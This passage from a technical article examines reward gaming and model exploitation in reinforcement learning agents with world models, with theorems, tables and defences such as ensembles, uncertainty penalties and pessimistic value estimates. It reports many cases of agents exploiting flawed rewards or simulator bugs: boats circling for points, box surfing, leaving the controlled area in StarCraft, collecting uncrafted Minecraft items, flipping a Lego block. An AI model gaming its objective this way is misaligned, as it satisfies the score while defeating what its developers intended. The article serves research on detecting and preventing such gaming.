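Another difference appears with small sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and almost any finite set of policies, there is a different, non-trivial reward function that never ranks two policies in the opposite order. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is an example. The 2026 paper found that the theorem needs one more condition, which excludes certain sets whose policies differ along only one dimension.

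Transition models have no matching guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, a reward of 1 for the correct action in each, and three policies. One policy is correct in both states, one is wrong in both, and one is correct only in the first. The three policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so no two models are safe but not equivalent. This failure is harmless because no model of this task can be exploited on those three policies. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets do have such a guarantee.

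### How far ahead a model is safe

Since strict safety is out of reach, the paper also defines a relaxed version. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions, so that each model shows a loss greater than ε from following the other's preference. The size of the model's error is δ. For each state and action, δ takes the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and it is the largest such share anywhere. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε-exploitation is impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than

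H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

When ε is 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability (δ = 0.01) is then safe for 11 steps. Extending that about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires a δ a hundred times smaller (0.0001).

Part of that severity comes from keeping the tolerance at 1 point. The highest possible return equals the effective horizon, so 1 point is 9 percent of that return at a horizon of 11 steps but only 1 percent at 101. The last column below uses the same bound with a tolerance of 10 percent of the highest possible return. With that tolerance, a tenfold improvement in accuracy allows a roughly tenfold longer horizon.

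| Model error (δ) | Safe steps, tolerance of 1 point | Safe steps, tolerance of 10% of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

At an effective horizon of about 333 steps, DreamerV3 would need a δ of roughly 1 in 110,000 for a tolerance of 1 point. The comparison is loose because DreamerV3 simulates only 16 steps before it uses its value function, and the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

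The formula is hard to use because a single badly predicted situation sets δ for the whole model, even if the agent never encounters it. In an environment without randomness, a model that predicts one definite next state and gets it wrong in one case has a δ of 1, and its safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 point is two steps.

The bound also describes the worst case, and the location of a model's errors can matter more than their size. The paper compares two exploitable models of a three-state environment at an effective horizon of 10 steps. The model with a δ of 0.81 caused inversions of at most 0.66 points, while the more accurate one, with a δ of 0.64, caused inversions of up to 4.35. The bound allowed more than 8 points for both.

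### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that an inverted pair exists, but not that an optimiser will find it. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the order in which training reaches different policies, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition also counts a proxy as hackable when it underrates an excellent policy. A reward for washing dishes is technically hackable because it underrates a policy that solves climate change, but an agent is very unlikely to stumble on that policy while learning to wash dishes.

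Experimental results are more mixed than "unavoidable" suggests. Pan and colleagues (2022), cited by Skalse and colleagues, trained agents on hand-made proxy rewards and found hacking in five of nine settings. The optimiser's curse is a reason to expect trouble with planners, and the same pressure acts on an agent that searches for high proxy reward without a model.

The theorem about rewards holds regardless of how the agent learns, so it applies to both the model-free A2C and MuZero. Experiments are needed to test whether agents with world models game their rewards more often, since neither theorem shows that they do.

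### A gap that reveals one failure and misses the other

The practical difference appears when the agent carries out its plan.

| | Reward matches the intention | Reward doesn't match the intention |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model** | The plan works as predicted and as intended | Reward gaming: the predicted reward arrives, but the purpose is missed |
| **Inaccurate model** | Model exploitation: the predicted reward doesn't arrive | Either failure, both or neither |

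When the reward is correct, model exploitation isn't specification gaming, because the agent scores badly on the stated objective. It can still do damage, as when a robot tries to drive through a wall that its model left out. In the bottom right cell, where both the reward and the model are wrong, one error can hide the other. If a boat's model failed to predict that the targets in the CoastRunners lagoon reappear, circling there would seem to earn few points, and the planner might race properly only because its model was wrong.

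Model exploitation leaves a gap between the return the agent predicted and the return it received. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, the average gap was 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans and about 2.1 for 10-step plans, though the two groups of plans didn't come from the same set of models. The paper measured the gap only at points at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so that the unobserved rewards after the end would carry less than 5 percent of the weight in the return.

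A gap shows that something in the agent is too optimistic, which isn't quite the same as being exploitable. A model can become less optimistic without getting much better at distinguishing good actions from bad ones. When Xu and colleagues retrained a robot world model on fresh failures, its optimism fell by 12.4 percentage points, but its predicted values fell for successful actions as well as failing ones. In another test, they labelled every altered recording a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. Optimism fell again, but on new data the average values of successes and failures were only 0.103 apart, compared with 0.282 under their own method.

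Reward gaming does not create a gap between the reward a model predicts and the reward the agent receives. If the CoastRunners agent had used a perfect world model, it would have predicted its lagoon score exactly. The small gap that *Dream-MPC* found on its pendulum task is evidence against model exploitation there, but the gap would have been just as small if the reward were flawed. Detecting gaming requires a separate measure of the intended outcome.

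### A bug in a hand-written simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to ride a box to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

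Inside the simulator, the seekers really did find the hiders and received the reward for it. If winning the simulated game was the whole aim, the agents were gaming a specification in Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense, which includes the training environment. But if the simulator stood in for a physical playground, it was a hand-written world model, and box surfing was model exploitation, because a real box wouldn't move. The label depends on where the designers need the behaviour to work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* likewise treats the failure of controllers that move from simulation to reality as model exploitation. An agent with no world model of its own can therefore exploit a model if it trains inside one.

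Dharna and colleagues classify such cases by how the developers fixed them. In a StarCraft II project they describe, agents learned to leave the area where the training software controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought the battle for them. The developers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues call the trick an exploit of the environment. If the developers had added a penalty instead, Dharna and colleagues would have called it hacking the reward function. This classification helps in planning repairs, but under either label the agents behaved the same way and received the full reward.

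In an older case, Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a physical circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One highly rated circuit was actually a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond test to score well. The circuits were tested in the physical world, not in a simulator, so there was no model to be wrong and the fault lay entirely in the score.

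### A reward predictor outside its training data

The reward predictor in DreamerV3 is trained to match an existing reward function. If it predicts a reward in an unfamiliar situation where the real function gives none, the agent doesn't receive that reward, so the mistake behaves like any other modelling error.

Several systems that train robot policies in video world models have no other reward function to imitate. Jiang and colleagues use a small image classifier to decide whether an imagined attempt succeeded, after finding that it worked about as well as a slower vision-language model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score the predicted frames. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the world model predicts success or failure along with each video. Its training data include near misses, which fail because of a small error in the robot's actions, so that the model learns to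 distinguish success from failure more precisely.

An imagined success in such a system can be false because the video shows a grasp that would never happen, or because the judge labels a miss as a grasp. Developers could tell which by running the same actions on the real robot and giving the same judge a video of the result. If the judge reports a failure, the imagined video was wrong, as it was when the box teleported into the humanoid's hand. If the judge reports a success while the object is still on the table, the policy has gamed the reward.

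One case falls between model exploitation and reward gaming. A smear or distortion that appears only in generated images may fool a judge that is reliable on real camera images, and the policy can then learn to produce it. The mistake is in the judge, but real footage won't contain the distortion, so the false success disappears when the policy runs in the real world, as it would if a dynamics error had caused it. For diagnosis, this counts as model exploitation, although the repair might be to retrain the judge.

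### A video world model trained on a flawed score

Developers usually train a world model to predict recordings, and the recordings show what it should have predicted. Some now add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates videos and earns reward according to an automatic score. That score is a specification that the world model itself can game.

*WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that generates video in response to movement commands, such as "forward" or "turn left". One score compared the camera's estimated path through the generated video with the commands, and the other rated the appearance of individual frames. The table shows results for videos of about 381 frames.

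| Score used in training | Single commands followed | Combined commands followed | Picture score (single commands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 19.7% | 1.90 |
| Picture score only | 35.9% | 11.5% | 4.19 |
| Command score only | 67.6% | 36.4% | −1.83 |
| Both | 76.6% | 54.8% | 3.72 |

When trained on only the picture score, the model learned to generate attractive videos in which little or nothing moved. It achieved the best picture score of the four but followed commands far less often than before training. When trained on only the command score, it followed commands better, but picture quality fell. When Wang and colleagues used both scores, each kept the model from exploiting the other. The gains in the last row are less certain than they look, because the training rewards and the test results come from the same kinds of measurement. Neither score penalised gradual drift in long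 videos, and heavy training made the drift worse, so Wang and colleagues kept the training short.

The frozen videos are reward gaming, since the generator actually received the score it was trained to maximize. But a generator that produces a still picture when given the command "forward" is also an inaccurate world model. A planner that relied on it would misjudge any plan that involved moving. Gaming during the model's training could therefore lead to model exploitation when an agent uses the model. This is an inference from the definitions, because Wang and colleagues tested the videos, not agents that learned from them.

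Other developers have looked for scores that are harder to raise just by making the video look good. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025), from Microsoft Research, uses a second network to infer the actions from the generated video, then compares them with the actions the model received. A frozen video would fail this check. The method improved action-following by 5 to 10 percent.

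*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses errors that last only a few frames. Scoring frames separately can miss flicker and jerky motion, and a judge that watches a whole long video may overlook one ignored command. Its judge compares two videos in chunks of four actions and takes a vote across the chunks. On 760 pairs of videos, it agreed with human ratings 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5.5 did. Human evaluators also preferred a world model trained on the judge's verdicts to one trained with the *WorldCompass* scores.

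*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained video models of robots on two general-purpose video scores and found four recurring ways the models exploited them. Some videos obscured physical errors with blur or shadow, some hardly moved, some simplified the background, and some broke physical laws while appearing to follow the instructions. The scores stayed within a narrow range during training and the videos barely improved, so the scores gave the models little useful guidance even where the models didn't exploit them.

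In a separate test, both scores gave positive rewards to all 60 clips in which the robot failed or the outcome was impossible to see. This evidence is limited because the test doesn't show whether those clips scored lower than 20 others that showed real progress, none of which got a zero from either score. The training method compares each clip with others made from the same prompt, so a positive reward for a failure does harm mainly when it is higher than the reward for a better clip.

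Li and colleagues built a judge that describes a clip before it is given the task, then checks the description against the task's requirements. Without a rule that set the reward for any established failure to zero, the judge still gave positive rewards to 48 of the 60 clips. With the rule, it rewarded none of them and still gave credit to all 20 clips that showed progress. But they had developed the judge on these same clips, and an automatic process produced the success and failure labels, so its error rate on new videos could be higher.

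## Defences against model exploitation and their effect on reward gaming

The usual defences against model exploitation change the world model or the way the agent uses it. Developers train several models instead of one, keep imagined rollouts short, or penalise plans whose results the models can't predict well. None of these defences corrects a badly written reward. The penalty may still limit gaming, but that depends largely on what behaviour the training data contain.

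### Several models instead of one

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues alternated between collecting real experience, fitting a neural network to it and training a policy inside that network. On a simulated swimming robot, the policy's predicted score rose during policy training while its real score fell. Ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as testing predictions on held-out data, weren't enough to prevent this.

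Kurutach and colleagues replaced the single network with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and in a different order. At each step of an imagined rollout, the program picked one network at random to predict the next state, so a policy couldn't exploit any one network's errors for long. When fewer than about 70 percent of the networks predicted an improvement, the program paused policy training to collect new real experience. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks did better than one, and the method matched model-free algorithms while using about a hundredth as much real data. Averaging the networks' predictions at each step worked less well and didn't prevent overfitting on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

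*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used an ensemble of five networks for planning. Each network outputs a probability distribution over next states, which represents randomness in the environment. Disagreement between the networks represents uncertainty from limited data. The planner scores an action sequence by its average reward over 20 imagined rollouts and replans after every action. This combination did best on three of four tasks, and a single network with point predictions did worst. But a single network with probabilistic predictions ranked above an ensemble of point predictors, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the improvement.

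The earlier example of a planner choosing among 1,000 plans shows the limits of an ensemble. With one model, the chosen plan had a predicted score of 4.6 and an actual score of 2.3. If the planner averages the scores from five models with independent errors of the same size, the predicted score is 3.5 and the actual score is 3.0. However, networks trained on the same data share some of their errors. For example, if no recording shows a gripper closing beside a mug, all five networks may wrongly predict that the mug comes up. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five models, the actual score is only 2.56, and adding more such models could raise it to no more than 2.65.

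### Short rollouts from real states

Many earlier methods started every imagined rollout at the beginning of the task, so a long task needed a long rollout. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, instead started rollouts from states the agent had visited. Their method, MBPO, runs the current policy in an ensemble of learned models for k steps from each of these states, then trains soft actor-critic, a model-free learner, on the results. Many short rollouts can cover a long task while limiting how much error builds up in each one.

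On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO worked best when rollouts lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, yet policies trained on rollouts of that length did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million.

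Predicted and real returns on Hopper were highly correlated. Across the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas model exploitation would produce overestimates.

The theory gives weaker support for short rollouts. Janner and colleagues proved a lower bound on the real return, but under their worst-case assumption it is highest at a rollout length of k = 0, where the agent doesn't use the model. The bound favoured short rollouts only after they replaced that assumption with measurements of how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the rollouts accordingly.

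A rollout of a few steps doesn't include the rewards that come later. The agent has to estimate those with its value function, so shortening rollouts makes it rely less on the dynamics model and more on value estimates.

### Charging a plan for its uncertainty

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, so real experience can't correct their models. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, dealt with this by changing the reward that the agent receives inside the model:

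r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalised. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a corridor that appears often in its recordings and a yard that rarely does. The table gives the total reward and total uncertainty for each route.

| Route | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
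|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Yard | 14 | 3 | 11 | 8 |

The robot switches from the yard to the corridor once λ exceeds 1.6. The penalty then keeps it out of any ditch in the yard that the model missed, but if the yard is safe, the robot earns 4 fewer points. If the networks all make the same confident mistake, the yard's uncertainty might be only 0.2. The yard then scores 13.6 at λ = 2, and the robot drives into the ditch.

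Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough. The proof can require a very large λ. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, its most general version sets λ to 99, so a model error of 0.01 leads to a penalty of at least 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. In practice, they tuned λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, which isn't guaranteed to be as large as the true error.

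MOPO scored higher on average than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, though scores varied widely between runs on several sets. Yu and colleagues also took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode was worth 1,809 points under the new reward, while MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. The penalty did not confine the agent to recorded behaviour because it depends on the model's estimated error rather than distance from the data.

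*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a detector to classify each combination of state and action as known or unknown, depending on whether the model can be relied on to be accurate there. Any unknown combination sends the imagined agent to a permanent HALT state, where it loses κ points at every step. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the MOReL code had no HALT state and that its halting penalty differed significantly from the published one. The benchmark results may therefore not test the algorithm as published.

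*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar boundary but ends the rollout there and gives a reward of 0 from then on. That deters an agent only if it could expect to earn more than 0 by continuing. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the agent could improve its score by entering the unknown region. Kidambi and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantee by setting κ so that each step in HALT earns the lowest possible reward.

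### The defences in current systems

These methods are now standard. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents the penalised reward r − λu, where u is the model's uncertainty, as the general defence for offline agents with a world model. It describes u as disagreement between networks, which measures uncertainty from lack of data more directly than the predicted standard deviation used in the original MOPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the penalty to train policies for real robots.

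*Dream-MPC* combines several defences. In its main version, the planner takes five action sequences from a trained policy, improves each with one gradient step, looks three steps ahead and replans after every action. It needs 15 evaluations of the world model per action, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces. Its uncertainty penalty is based on disagreement between value functions instead of between dynamics models.

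The small gap between predicted and actual returns on the two-link pendulum came from another version, which is built on Dreamer, plans 15 steps ahead and has no uncertainty penalty, so the penalty can't explain that result. The paper attributes the small gap to the short horizon and the replanning, but it didn't test this by measuring the gap without them.

Where the paper tested the penalty, the results were mixed. Removing it from the strongest version of *Dream-MPC* changed the scores on three of four tasks by less than 3 percent and raised success on the fourth from 67 to 100 percent. Adding it to TD-MPC2's own planner barely affected one group of tasks but cut the average score on another from 761 to 166, almost entirely because the score on one reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399.

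Disagreement between value functions was still a good warning sign. In a task where a simulated dog had to run, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93.

### When a perfect model made agents fail

If errors in the dynamics were the main problem, a perfect model would make these defences unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and keeping everything else the same. The test used MOBILE, then the leading offline method with an uncertainty penalty. The recorded training data came from a partly trained policy ("medium"), from the whole course of its training ("mixed"), or from the partly trained policy and an expert combined ("medium-expert"). A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100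 matches an expert.

| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
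| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, five of MOBILE's nine scores fell by more than 80 percent, and two barely changed. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so MOBILE's uncertainty penalty becomes zero. The penalties in MOPO and similar methods also become zero, which makes all these methods the same procedure, so Sims and colleagues treat the result as a failure of the whole family.

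The cause is the value function. Suppose the recordings cover positions 0 to 5 on a line, the agent moves at most one position per step, and every rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts three steps. The agent can then reach position 8 only on the last step. Training uses the estimated value of position 8 to update the value of position 7, but never updates the value of position 8, because no rollout continues from there. If the network wrongly values position 8 at 50 points, training never corrects the error. The error raises the estimated value of position 7, then position 6, and the policy learns to move towards position 8 regardless of the reward function. Sims and colleagues call positions like 8 edge-of-reach states.

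They confirmed the explanation in a small environment where the agent moves around a plane. With 10-step rollouts in a 30-step task, the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When they supplied correct values for only those states, about 0.4 percent of the states in training, the agent learned the task. On one of the benchmark tasks, the value estimates grew so large that they implied rewards of around 100 million per step, although the rewards in the imagined rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

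The remedy, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, which removes most of the unsupported high ones. It works with perfect dynamics, as the last column of the table shows. With learned dynamics, it performs about as well as the penalty methods, without penalising model uncertainty.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties addressed the edge-of-reach problem by accident. A model is usually most uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. A low score after training in a world model is therefore not enough to show model exploitation, since the cause may be the value function.

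The finding is limited because learned models of these benchmark robots are already very accurate and leave little for a policy to exploit. In harder environments, both problems could occur together. The finding also does not account for the clearest cases of model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber selected their Doom controller by its survival time in whole imagined games, without a value function, and the predicted video visibly showed the box sliding to the humanoid's hand.

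### A better model of the world with the wrong reward

The guarantees for MOPO and MOReL concern the return under whatever reward function the agent has, even if that function is a flawed proxy. Yu and colleagues point out that with perfect dynamics and no uncertainty, MOPO recovers the optimal policy. But under the CoastRunners reward, a policy that circles in the lagoon scores higher than one that races.

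An uncertainty penalty could even favour circling in the lagoon. A boat that has circled there many times has plenty of data on it, so its model predicts the next lap well. Suppose circling earns 14 points with an uncertainty of 0.2, while racing earns 10 with an uncertainty of 0.5. At λ = 2, the penalised scores are 13.6 and 9, so the penalty widens circling's lead from 4 points to 4.6. Correcting a model can also remove accidental protection, as it would for the boat whose model failed to predict that the targets reappear.

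None of these experiments tested whether a more accurate model leads to more gaming, which is inferred from the mathematics. A direct test would give agents the same flawed reward and models of different accuracy, then measure the intended reward. Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment came closest, but its planner used only the true simulator, so it can't show whether a worse model would have reduced the gaming.

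The inference also assumes that the rest of the agent works. In the experiments by Sims and colleagues, agents trained with perfect dynamics pursued erroneous value estimates and scored badly on the reward they were given, so they were not competent enough to game it.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Pessimism about unfamiliar situations might also limit gaming by keeping an agent close to its recordings. If those show only acceptable behaviour, the agent has fewer chances to find a loophole. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained offline agents with rewards that were all zero, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On many sets of recordings, the agents still behaved well. On Hopper they often moved faster and stayed upright longer than the policy that had made the recordings,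 and some outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid containing a key, which is the goal, and lava. Each recording in the data stopped early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there until the end. The learning algorithm assigned low values to anything missing from the data, including whatever would have followed a recording that stopped early. It therefore favoured the long recordings, which ended at the key. The agent reached the key under all three wrong rewards, whereas an agent that only imitated the recorded actions failed.

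They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises the reward it is given, subject to staying within the situations and actions covered by the data. The agent then does well on the true reward if every policy that meets this constraint and scores highly on the wrong reward also scores highly on the true one. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, but the experiments named above used methods without a world model, so the protection is only a theoretical result for agents with one.

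Its main condition is hard to meet. Even if recordings of people finishing the boat race contained no laps of the lagoon, some players might have turned back for a target they had missed, and an agent could join those turns into a loop. Recordings of players chasing points would already contain the loop. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. They also note that broader data allow a better policy when the reward is right but can make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward.

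MOPO's jumping cheetah also suggests that this kind of penalty could protect less against reward gaming as models improve. The penalty shrinks wherever the model generalises well, including for behaviour the recordings never covered, so a better model could let the agent move further from the recorded behaviour. This too is an inference, since Yu and colleagues gave the cheetah the reward they intended.

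Another approach measures closeness to a trusted reference policy instead of to a set of recordings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxy rewards that track the intended reward under the reference policy but stop doing so under optimisation. Its theory favours penalising differences in how often the trained and reference policies visit each combination of state and action, measured by the χ² divergence. The usual penalty in language-model training compares only the probabilities of actions. In experiments across several realistic settings, the penalty on visits reduced reward hacking more than the penalty on action probabilities did.

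Small differences in action can lead to large differences in outcome. A policy that has a 1 percent chance of departing from the reference at each step has a 95 percent chance of departing at least once in 300 steps, and one departure may be enough to enter the lagoon. An explicit world model could help because it predicts which states a policy will visit. Kidambi and colleagues make a similar point about MOReL. It penalises visits to unknown states, whereas the model-free methods they compare it with have to keep the policy close to the one that made the recordings.

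Agents that can still collect new experience often have a reason to seek out disagreement between the models instead of avoiding it. Kurutach and colleagues suggest sending the policy to places where the models disagree, to gather the data needed to resolve it. This means changing the minus sign in the penalised reward formula to a plus. The same ensemble would then steer the agent towards unfamiliar situations, including any loopholes missing from the recorded data.

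## Whether foresight lets agents find loopholes they have never tried

An agent with a world model may be able to find a loophole without first encountering it through exploration. It can combine things it learned on separate occasions into a plan it has never carried out. If that plan exploits a flaw in the reward, the agent could game its objective on the first attempt. A model-free learner would have to come across the loophole by chance, collect the reward and then learn to repeat what it did.

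### What the argument assumes

The conclusion follows if four things are true:

1. The planner can score action sequences that the agent has never performed.
2. The world model represents the loophole, so it predicts correctly what those actions would do.
3. The agent's reward estimate is high for the predicted result.
4. Nothing else in the objective counts against the plan, such as a penalty or a larger reward for doing the task properly.

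Any agent that searches with a world model can score action sequences it has never tried. An actor trained in imagination, like Dreamer's, is closer to a model-free learner because it has to find the loophole by chance, but it can do so in imagined rollouts, which are far easier to generate than real attempts. The other three conditions can fail, each for a different reason.

### A loophole ten moves long

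Suppose a game awards 100 points for making ten particular moves in the right order and nothing for partial progress. Each turn offers four moves, and the game restarts after ten turns. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so random play finds the right one about once in a million attempts. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran one of its robot arms at two moves a second. At that speed, a million attempts would take about two months.

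A planner needs no practice at the full sequence if its model predicts all ten transitions correctly and its reward estimate is right for the last one. The agent could have seen each transition in a different game, starting from a different position. If the game has 500 positions, the model covers 2,000 transitions, and the planner can work backwards from the reward in ten passes over them, or 20,000 look-ups.

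| How the agent looks for the sequence | Real attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Random play | About 1,050,000 |
| Trial and error, if every correct move also earned points | About 30 |
| Working backwards through a complete and correct model | 1 |
| Scoring 1,000 random sequences in the same model | 1, but the search has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the right sequence |

Planners for complicated tasks can't list every state, so in practice they are closer to the last row. MuZero, for example, uses its networks to guide the search towards promising moves. Those networks learn from the agent's past experience, which in this example contains no evidence of the 100 points. Training in imagination can explore more possibilities. Wu and colleagues give 16,000 as a typical batch size for training a policy on imagined rollouts with a single graphics processor, so about 66 such batches would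 hold a million random attempts.

Errors in the model also compound. If each of the ten predictions has a 95 percent chance of being right, the whole chain is right about 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent per prediction, that falls to about 11 percent. But a failed attempt shows the agent where its model was wrong, so it might still need only a handful of tries.

The advantage nearly disappears when the moves leading to a loophole earn points from the start. A learner that keeps each move that earned points needs only about 30 attempts. CoastRunners awarded points at every target, so the agent could find the lagoon loophole without foresight. Planning should matter most for loopholes that earn points only at the end of a long sequence of moves.

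### Bugs missing from the model

Many known loopholes are bugs, which ordinary experience may never reveal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive as long as possible with as little shooting as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they earned the survival reward without flying. These agents had no world model. A world model trained only on normal flights would probably have predicted that the plane would move forward, so a planner using it would have had no reason to try the trick.

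Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in Minecraft. OpenAI trained an agent to imitate human players, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it, so the agent learned to collect rewards this way. Here too, the agent didn't plan with a predictive model, and a model trained on people crafting normally might have missed the glitch.

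A compressed model could even omit a loophole that appears in its training data. For example, MuZero's latent state may discard details that have never mattered for predicting reward, value or policy.

Other loopholes use only normal game mechanics. In the StarCraft II project whose agents learned to run out of bounds, the designers also rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that recover over time, and according to Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units. Any good model of the game would include both damage and recovery, so a planner could combine them into this cycle before ever trying it.

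Trial and error is therefore better for finding unknown bugs, while planning is better for finding new combinations of known mechanics. Trial and error may lose its advantage once an agent has triggered a bug by accident, because the event enters the agent's training data and a planner can then look for other uses of the bug.

### What the agent expects the loophole to pay

A planner that correctly predicts a loophole will exploit it only if it also predicts a high reward for doing so. That prediction depends on whether the reward is a written formula or a learned estimate.

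Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead. A planner that applied this reward to predicted states would give a flipped block a high score the first time it predicted one.

A learned reward predictor might not recognize a loophole that the agent has never tried. The one in *DayDreamer* learned only from rewards that the robots had already received. If all the rewarded examples showed a red block on top of a blue one, the predictor could associate the reward with stacking and give the flipped block a low score. The agent would then miss a loophole in the real reward function. Wu and colleagues note that designers can also write the reward as a function of the decoded sensor readings. Doing so would remove this accidental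 protection.

The estimate can also be too high. Developers often train a reward model because accurate judgements, such as a person's, are too expensive to collect at every step. They can keep improving it during training by having people judge the new things the agent does. These updates matter even for model-free agents. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which agents trained against a frozen reward predictor in three Atari games got high predicted scores and low real ones.

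A planner could find an outcome that the reward model overrates before anyone has judged anything similar, and the reward model would then be corrected only after the agent had carried out the plan. That is soon enough if the robot has dropped a block, but not if it has done irreversible damage. Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment is the closest example, although its planner used the true simulator instead of a learned model.

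This problem is more serious the worse reward models generalise. An imperfect reward model is good enough if the outcomes it rates highest are good. But the optimiser's curse applies to reward models too, so accuracy on typical outcomes is only weak evidence that the highest-rated ones are good. Penalising unfamiliar outcomes could help, though it would also rule out some good ones.

Errors in the dynamics model can make the reward estimate meaningless. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) uses a video game called Shooter, in which explosions on the screen show how much reward the agent receives. A flawed model can predict a screen that never occurs in the real game. Data about real screens can't determine what that screen is worth, so a reward function could be right about every real state and still give it any value. An agent that pursues such a screen is exploiting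 its model. In the paper's experiments, even "perfect" reward functions could lead to catastrophic planning failures when the model was flawed.

### Loopholes that foresight rules out

An agent that looks further ahead can also see when a loophole isn't worth taking. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a small demonstration on a 25-cell grid from a teaching tool. The agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits lie four steps from the start, and entering either one ends the episode. Each ordinary step subtracts 0.1 points, and the discount factor is 0.95.

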